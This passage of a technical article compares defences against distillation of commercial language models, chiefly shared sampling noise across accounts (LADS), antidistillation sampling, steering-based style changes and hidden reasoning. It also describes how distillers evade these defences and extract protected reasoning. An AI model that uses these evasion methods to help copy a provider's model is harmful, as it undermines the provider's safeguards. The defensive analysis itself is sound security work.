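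Engineers can remove the drift in several ways. Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels that always add numbers in the same order, and *EigenAI* (2026) takes a similar approach. Zhao and colleagues keep the ordinary kernels but process each prompt separately and then pad every batch to the same size. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) processes prompts together in rows of fixed width. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fixes the values that a server uses to choose among its kernels.

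| Method | Measured cost compared with ordinary serving |
|---|---|
| Same order in every kernel (Thinking Machines Lab) | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 answers |
| Same order in every kernel (*EigenAI*) | about 1.8% more latency |
| Same batch size (Zhao and colleagues) | 32.6 ms instead of 19.4 ms per step |
| Same row width (Qi and colleagues) | 0.5 to 0.8% more latency |
| Same choice of kernels (Xin and colleagues) | 4 to 17% more time per token |

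The tests used different models and hardware, so the table can't rank the methods. The built-in options in common serving software are slower. In one test by Gond and colleagues, a single request that needed repeatable arithmetic cut the output of a batch of 11 requests from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their system lets the server run normally, then rechecks the tokens in groups of fixed size and redoes any that differ. It checks only the requests that need it, so a provider could use it just for buckets that cover mathematics and code.

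None of this makes answers match across all of a company's hardware. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results when the GPU model, software, parameter compression and division of the model among GPUs all stayed the same. LADS may couple two requests that run months apart on different GPUs, and some drift between them is unavoidable.

For LADS alone, repeatable arithmetic is therefore hard to justify if it adds more than a few percent overhead. It would also make the duplicates that ordinary customers receive match more exactly. But some companies want it for other reasons. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek built kernels for repeatable arithmetic, with minimal overhead, to help with debugging and to keep training consistent with live use. A provider that already runs such kernels gets the tighter coupling with no extra overhead.

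### Speculative decoding and new models

Many services save time with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. In the usual version, the server keeps a proposed token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)), where p is the large model's distribution and q is the draft model's. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from a corrected distribution. Each account's answers still follow the large model's probabilities. But they now depend on the draft model as well as the noise, so changing the draft model can make two coupled answers differ.

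Daliri and colleagues, who proved the Gumbel-max bound, also give a version without this problem. Both models choose a token with the same Gumbel noise, and the server keeps the small model's proposal only if the large model chooses the same token. The answer is exactly what the large model would have produced alone, but the server may reject more proposals. If the two distributions are 0.2 apart, the usual method keeps 80 percent of proposals, while this one keeps at least 67 percent. With four proposals per pass, the usual method yields about 3.4 tokens per pass and this one at least 2.6. The real loss should be smaller, because agreement in their tests was often well above the guaranteed minimum.

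Updating the large model similarly weakens coupling, because accounts that send the same prompt before and after the update share noise but sample from different probabilities. If a provider offers several models at once, it should use one set of counts for all of them or include the model's name in the seed. Otherwise, an account's first requests to each model would share noise, and a customer who wanted independent opinions from two models would not get them.

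Faults in the coupling are easy to miss because customers receive normal answers even when a server ignores the seed. The provider can check for them by recomputing a sample of answers. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that compares each token with the one a reference copy of the model picks using the same Gumbel noise, allowing for small rounding differences. With Llama 3.1 8B, the test reliably detected, within a few thousand tokens, a wrong seed, a temperature of 1.1 or parameters compressed to 4 bits.

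### Settings that customers control

Some services let customers choose the seed so that they can repeat a result. A distiller could avoid the coupling by choosing a different seed for every request, so the provider has to ignore or reject these seeds. It could still let customers reproduce an answer by allowing an account to repeat one of its own earlier requests with the original noise. The prompt and settings would have to stay the same, because a customer who could vary them while the noise stayed fixed could work out the noise.

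Letting users choose the temperature weakens the coupling without removing it. If one account asks for a colour at temperature 1 and another asks at 0.5, shared Gumbel noise gives them the same colour 83 percent of the time instead of always. If every token in a longer answer behaved this way, the first difference would come after about six tokens. A distiller could therefore give each account its own temperature, and the only drawback would be some variation in the quality of the answers. A distiller could vary top-p, top-k and penalties for repeated words in the same way.

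Anthropic has already removed several of these controls. Its *migration guide* states that on Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, a request that sets temperature, top_p or top_k to a non-default value returns an error. The guide recommends guiding the model through the prompt instead, and adds that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs. It does not present the change as a defence against copying, but LADS would have fewer client settings to handle on these models. OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, silently ignores the three settings for Opus 4.7, so a customer may wrongly believe that a temperature has taken effect.

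Customers can still choose how much effort the model puts into a request. Claude Opus 5 also reasons before it answers unless the customer turns this off, and Anthropic omits the reasoning text by default. This reasoning is a problem for LADS because its length may differ between two coupled requests, and words at the same position in the two visible answers would then be sampled with different noise. A provider could use one stream of noise for the reasoning and start a second at the first visible token. Each account would keep both guarantees, and the visible answers would at least begin with matching noise. We don't know how much coupling this would restore, because the different reasoning would already have changed the token probabilities.

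### Protecting and changing the key

The random number generators that come with common serving software are not secure enough for LADS. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that several widely used serving frameworks use the Mersenne Twister by default. Anyone who sees 624 consecutive outputs can reconstruct its internal state and predict the rest. A customer sees tokens instead of the raw outputs, which makes reconstruction harder but is not guaranteed to prevent it.

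A keyed cryptographic generator removes this weakness, but it does not protect against an intruder who reads the key κ from a server's memory. The provider can limit this risk by keeping κ on a small, separate system that computes F_κ(s) and sends only the result to the server that runs the model. The server expands this value into the noise for one answer. An intruder on that server would learn the noise for the requests it handled, but could not compute the noise for any others.

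Changing the key regularly limits the damage from a leak, but it ends the coupling between old and new requests. If a distiller used its accounts one after another and the provider changed the key between them, every answer would have its own noise. The provider should therefore keep each key for longer than it expects a campaign to last. With a new key every three months, a distiller who worked for a year would get at most four separate draws for each bucket and count.

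A change of key is also the right time to reset all counts to zero or introduce a new bucketing function, because doing either under the old key would make accounts reuse seeds. During the changeover, each stored count needs a label identifying its key, so that no server combines a new count with the old key. The provider should then destroy the old key, because a distiller who obtained it could use it to learn more from answers already collected.

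### What the counts reveal

Diao and colleagues point out that LADS needs no extra user content beyond the counts, but the counts are sensitive. With a million narrow buckets, an account's counts could show that its owner had asked repeatedly about a particular illness, a divorce or a new job. The counts could also outlast the conversations, and a business might object if its contract forbids the provider from keeping information about its prompts.

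The provider can hide the subjects by replacing each bucket number with a keyed code that differs between accounts. A thief who copied the database but not the key would see that an account had counts of 40, 7 and 1, but not what they were about. The provider's staff could still spot the unusually narrow traffic of a possible distiller from the sizes of the counts alone. Anyone with both the key and the bucketing function could check an account for a chosen subject, so few people should have access to both.

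If the service deletes an account's counts but keeps its key, the account will start to reuse seeds. Switching the account to fresh noise would avoid this, but a distiller could then escape the coupling by asking for deletion. It is better to keep only the account's highest count in any bucket and restart every bucket just above it. That number doesn't record which subjects the account asked about, and the account's later answers remain independent of its earlier ones.

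## Choosing between this and other defences

LADS is unusual because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Most defences researchers have proposed change the text so that a student model learns less from it. Customers receive the changed text too, unless the provider can tell them apart from distillers. The companies that have described their defences mainly hide part of the output, block suspicious requests and close accounts.

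### Antidistillation sampling

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed the best-known way of changing the text. Before each draw, the provider's software estimates how much every possible next token would hurt a student that trained on it, then shifts probability towards the more harmful ones. It samples token x with probability

p(x) = (1/Z) × exp(log p_T(x)/τ + λΔ(x))

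Here p_T(x) is the teacher's own probability for x after the text so far, τ is the temperature, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Δ(x) is the estimated harm to a student, and λ sets the strength of the defence. With λ = 0, the formula gives ordinary sampling.

The provider can't see the distiller's student, so it calculates Δ with a small stand-in called the proxy student. Let θ be the proxy's parameters and ℓ(θ) its loss on a task that the provider wants to protect, such as a set of mathematics problems. One training step of size η on token x moves the parameters to θ + η∇log p_θ(x). For small η, this changes the loss by about η times

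Δ(x) = ⟨∇ℓ(θ), ∇log p_θ(x)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product of the two gradients. A positive value means that learning to produce x makes the proxy worse at the task.

Calculating this directly would take a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary, at every step of every answer. Savani and colleagues avoid the expense by using the fact that an inner product is symmetric. The same number is also the rate at which log p_θ(x) changes as the parameters move along ∇ℓ(θ), the direction in which the proxy's loss rises fastest. The provider therefore makes one spoiled copy of the proxy in advance, with parameters θ + ε∇ℓ(θ) for some small ε, and uses

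Δ(x) ≈ [log p_spoiled(x) − log p_θ(x)] / ε

One run of each copy scores the whole vocabulary. A token scores high if the spoiled copy gives it a higher probability than the original does.

To see the effect on a customer, suppose the scores for the three colours are −0.5, 0 and 0.5.

| Token | Δ | Probability at λ = 0 | Probability at λ = 1 | Probability at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | −0.5 | 0.500 | 0.325 | 0.179 |
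| Blue | 0 | 0.300 | 0.322 | 0.292 |
| Green | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.353 | 0.529 |

At λ = 2, everyone who asks for a colour gets Green more than half the time, although the unmodified model would output it only a fifth of the time. The method deliberately changes the model's output distribution. It relies on long answers having many places where several tokens would serve the reader equally well but some would teach a student model less.

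Savani and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model as the teacher, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the proxy and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the student. Because the proxy and the student came from different families, they also tested whether scores from one model carry over to another. The teacher could keep an accuracy of 70 percent while training on its answers left the student scoring lower than before distillation. Raising the temperature enough to make the answers equally useless to the student cut the teacher's accuracy to 20 percent.

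Accuracy scores miss some of the harm to readers. In one sample from a setting with 82 percent teacher accuracy, the solution reads normally apart from a few stray words, such as "Stingy Betty" for a girl who is saving up for a wallet. In a sample from a setting with about 71 percent, the reasoning starts by repeating the word "fiber" over and over and refusing to help with sales calculations, but the visible answer solves the problem correctly. That sample passes an accuracy test, though a paying customer who read the reasoning might be dissatisfied.

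### Tests against a distiller who adapts

The student in those experiments trained on every answer just as it arrived. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, trained a second student that gave more weight to the answers that seemed most useful for the task. It sent no extra queries. They also tried a cheaper defence, the product of experts, which samples from

p(x) ∝ p_T(x)^(1−γ) × p_S(x)^γ

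where p_S is the proxy's probability and γ is between 0 and 1. This pulls the teacher towards text that a weaker model might have written, and it needs no gradients. The table gives one representative setting of each defence.

| Test | Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
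| GSM8K | Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH | None | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1× |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH | Product of experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

A student that adapted to antidistillation sampling was roughly 50 percent more accurate on both tests than one trained passively. On GSM8K, the defence lowered the passive student's accuracy by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only about 5, and it lowered the teacher's by about 5 as well. The provider's customers therefore lost about as much accuracy as the adaptive distiller did, and they waited nearly three times as long for answers.

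The MATH results are less certain. They average three runs, and the product of experts' passive score of 9 has a standard error of 2.9 points. The readability comparison is firmer. A language model graded how easily a person could check the reasoning, and it gave high marks to more of the product-of-experts answers on both tests. Its grades agreed well with a human rater's on a sample of 30.

Libon and colleagues varied the distiller's resources instead. They kept the original models and 5,231 GSM8K problems, and looked at settings where the teacher still solved at least 70 percent of problems. In the original test, a setting that lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 20 percent lowered the student's by about 40 percent. Simple clean-up of the collected text, with no further queries, recovered much of the student's loss and raised it above its undistilled score at every setting. When the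 distiller could send twice as many queries as it had problems, and so retry those the teacher got wrong, the three mildest settings had almost no effect.

Libon and colleagues suggest that a fair test should allow at least as many retries as an honest customer would need. If all problems were equally hard, a customer whose model is right 70 percent of the time would need 1/0.7 ≈ 1.4 attempts on average to get a correct answer, and more if some problems were much harder than others. A stronger defence produces more wrong answers, so it justifies more retries. At the stronger settings, this many retries was enough for a nearly complete recovery.

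Some services let customers write the first words of the model's answer. With that option and a larger query budget, the student recovered almost fully at every setting tested. Anthropic removed the option starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a provider that relies on changed probabilities should probably do the same.

Later training can also undo the harm. Javaheri and colleagues found that the damage from low and mild settings vanished after reinforcement learning. This is plausible, because reinforcement learning grades the student's own attempts and can therefore correct bad habits the student learned from damaged text. Javaheri and colleagues argue for defences that act on batches of queries instead of single answers. LADS is one such defence, since it has no effect on an answer taken alone, but Diao and colleagues did not test it on students that later went through reinforcement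 learning.

A fair comparison must also account for the two methods' different targets. Antidistillation sampling degrades the first answer to every prompt, even for a distiller with a single account, while LADS leaves that answer intact and reduces the value of further answers from other accounts. Giving some answers more weight can't turn duplicates into fresh draws, so it should help a student less against LADS when coupled answers are identical. When they are only similar, an adaptive student might still pick out the useful differences.

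### Changing the style or the content

Antidistillation sampling runs a second model for every token. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, avoid this by changing the style of the reasoning, and only for users whom the provider has already flagged. They wrote instructions for four styles:

- **Scratchpad**: informal thinking aloud.
- **Distractor**: a digression into an irrelevant problem.
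- **Dead-end**: a wrong approach, which the model then corrects.
- **Jargon**: dense technical language.

For each style, they compared the teacher's internal activations on 200 ordinary answers with those on 200 styled answers to the same problems. The average difference gives a direction v, which they scale to length 1. While the model writes, the software changes each activation x at a chosen layer to

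x + α‖x‖v

where α sets the strength. Multiplying by the length of x keeps the push in proportion as activations grow or shrink. The prompt needs no extra instructions, and no second model has to run.

A keyed function of the request's details, such as the user, the session and the time, gives a seed that selects the style. Repeated requests get different styles, so that a distiller can't learn to recognise one style and filter it out. LADS begins with similar steps, but uses them to treat matching requests from different accounts alike.

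When a 12-billion-parameter Gemma teacher used the four styles in equal shares, four students' accuracy on mathematics fell by roughly 6 to 12 percent. The strongest student, Qwen3-8B, lost 6 to 7 percent. In one case, the distractor style alone lowered student accuracy on GSM8K by 32 percent, and the teacher got its own best GSM8K score in that style. The effect was much smaller on multiple-choice tests.

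The defence has two serious weaknesses. First, a capable language model can rewrite the answers in a plain style that students learn from easily. In some cases the rewritten digressions and dead ends were more useful than before, apparently because they contained more detail. Second, the provider must detect most of a distiller's traffic. The harm became pronounced only when at least 75 percent of the training answers were in an altered style, and at 50 percent or below the students did about as well as without the defence. A provider that can identify three-quarters of a distiller's traffic could close the accounts instead. Ngo and Chattopadhyay reply that a ban warns the distiller, who then opens new accounts, while altered answers waste its money until it has trained a student.

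Steering a model in this way is already practical in a commercial service. Willison (2026) quotes a June 2026 announcement in which Anthropic said that some new safeguards against using Claude to develop competing models would be invisible to users and would work by methods that include steering vectors. The company estimated that these safeguards would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, and contrasted them with its interventions against distillation, which users can see. If a hidden system flags a customer by mistake, the customer has no way to know why the answers have become worse, or to appeal.

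Simpler changes seem to do even less. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine configurations using 10,000 prompts, with Qwen3-14B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student. MATH-500 and HumanEval+ scores are percentages, and MT-Bench grades conversation from 1 to 10. The last column gives the teacher's average fall in score on the same three tests, as a measure of what customers lose.

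| Defence | Student on MATH-500 | Student on HumanEval+ | Student on MT-Bench | Loss to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | none |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Moderate paraphrase | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 3.4% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 5.2% |
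| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| Answers cut at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Answers cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 1.4% |

Most of the differences are too small to interpret. The standard error is about 2.2 percentage points for a score of 91.5 percent on HumanEval+'s 164 problems, and about 2.1 points for a score of 67.8 percent on 500 mathematics problems. Raising the share of wrong answers did steadily lower the conversation grade. Only removing the worked reasoning had a large effect, more than halving the student's mathematics score while leaving its coding score intact.

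That result should be treated with caution, because the teacher's own mathematics score fell from 78.4 to 12.6 percent. Jiang describes the defence as stripping the reasoning from a finished response and returning the final answer, which shouldn't turn right answers into wrong ones. The filter may well have lost or garbled many answers. If so, hiding the reasoning without damaging the answers would harm customers much less than the table suggests, and part of the harm to the student may have come from damaged training data.

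The student was also already a capable model from the same family as the teacher, and the table has no scores for it before distillation, so we can't tell how much improvement any defence could have prevented. Jiang tested neither antidistillation sampling nor coupling, and the distiller was passive, so we can't use these figures to rank LADS against the nine configurations.

### What providers report using

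Anthropic and OpenAI both concentrate on the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许 on Anthropic's October 2026 announcement, reports that a student trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 percent. The difference is 8.6 points, but without the student's starting score we don't know what share of its gain that represents. Allouah and colleagues also found that students learned a fair amount from the summaries that commercial models display.

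许 describes three layers of defence at Anthropic. The first restricts access to reasoning. On Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the earlier part of a conversation, which blocks one way of getting the model to reveal its earlier reasoning. The second is a two-stage classifier that detects and blocks attempts to extract reasoning, with a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. The third penalises repeated attempts. Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that persist, and since 24 September it has charged for requests it blocks. It has also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

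These measures forced some developers to rewrite their software, and Anthropic gave up what it called meaningful revenue from trillions of tokens that distillers would have bought. Wrongly blocking even 0.1 percent of legitimate requests could mean a million blocked requests a day at a service that handles a billion.

Anthropic's estimate of a 90 to 99 percent cut in harvested data also covers only reasoning tokens. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number extracted is "10 to 100 times lower" than before. That count excludes distillers who collect only visible answers and those Anthropic has failed to recognise. The figure therefore can't be compared with a fall in a student's test score, such as those measured for LADS.

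Leaving a model's reasoning out of its responses is not enough to hide it. In the campaign that OpenAI disclosed in September, the operators could get the model to reproduce its reasoning without breaking any encryption or accessing stored conversations.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes a response that layers model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that, in an internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. Classifiers now also check what the model sends to outside tools, and the service discards the stored reasoning if a customer edits an earlier message.

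Enforcement has grown too. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), another Chinese news report, says that OpenAI closes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts in a week and removes whole networks at once. It also describes an experiment in which student models trained on exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than those trained on summaries and final answers.

O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning because customers pay for it and need it. When an agent works unattended, its reasoning often gives the first sign that something has gone wrong, and a customer who can't see it may not notice until the agent has done damage. LADS avoids this problem because it doesn't hide the reasoning.

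Neither company lists sharing sampling noise across accounts among its defences. A company could do this without disclosing it, but comparing two accounts would reveal it.

### Comparing and combining the defences

The table treats each defence on its own. The third column concerns a distiller who spreads its queries over hundreds or thousands of accounts.

| Defence | Cost to ordinary users | Effect against many accounts | Evidence | Known weakness |
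|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling (LADS) | None within one account; duplicates between accounts | Strong if the accounts cover the same subjects | Small students lost 25 to 69% of their gain under full sharing; passive distiller only | Accounts that each keep to one subject |
| Antidistillation sampling | Lower accuracy, odd text, about 3 to 4 times the generation time | Changes every answer, but more accounts allow more retries | Original study and several outside tests | Clean-up, retries and selective training recover much of the loss |
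| Product of experts | Lower accuracy, about 1.6 to 2.3 times the generation time | Same as above | One study, with an adaptive student | Adaptive student keeps most of its score |
| Style changes | None unless flagged | Only on accounts the provider flags | One study with four students | Rewriting by a capable model; needs about 75% of answers altered |
| Paraphrasing | Teacher's scores fall 3 to 7% | Changes every answer | One pair of models | No clear harm to the student |
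| Deliberate wrong answers | Teacher's scores fall 2 to 10% | Changes every answer | One pair of models | Little effect on mathematics or code |
| Hidden or summarised reasoning | Customers can't check the model's work | Applies to every account | Companies' own tests | Summaries and answers still teach |
| Blocking classifiers | Under 0.1% of legitimate requests blocked at Anthropic | Applies to every request | Companies' own figures | Extraction attempts the classifier doesn't recognise |
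| Closing accounts | Mistaken bans | Only on accounts the provider can link | Counts of closed accounts, not students' scores | Replacement accounts |

None of the tests above combined coupling with another defence, so any argument for doing so rests on how the methods work. Closing accounts looks like the best defence to combine with coupling. A distiller who loses an account under ordinary sampling can replace it and keep collecting independent answers. Under LADS, the new account's count restarts at one in every bucket, so it gets sampling noise that the distiller has already received.

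When all accounts share every seed, the limit on the effective sample size is proportional to the number of prompts per account, so closing accounts sooner can lower it substantially. With a correlation of 0.1 between coupled answers, closing each account after an average of 100 prompts instead of 667 lowers the limit from 6,670 to 1,000, no matter how many replacements the distiller opens. The limit holds only while the provider keeps the same key and the accounts work on the same subjects. A distiller that rearranges its accounts to avoid the coupling produces busier or narrower traffic, which the provider can detect.

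Hidden reasoning also works well with coupling, because they protect different material. Hiding the reasoning withholds what distillers value most, and coupling makes extra copies of the visible answers less useful to them. The visible answer needs a separate stream of noise from the reasoning. Classifiers require no change to the coupling, since they act before or after sampling.

If style changes give two flagged accounts different styles for the same prompt, their answers will diverge almost at once, and the coupling will be wasted. To prevent this, the provider could choose the style from the LADS seed instead of from the request's details. Matching requests would then share both style and noise, while a repeated request from one account could still get a new style.

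Antidistillation sampling can technically be combined with coupling, because the same shared noise can select tokens from the altered probabilities. Coupling would also address part of its weakness to retries, since a retry from another account at the same count would return much the same answer, although a retry from the same account would still be a fresh draw. But customers would then get both altered answers and duplicates, and the provider would lose distribution preservation, the main reason to prefer LADS. On the present evidence, a provider that wants coupling should first pair it with account enforcement and protected reasoning, and change the text only if its own tests against an adaptive distiller show a further benefit.
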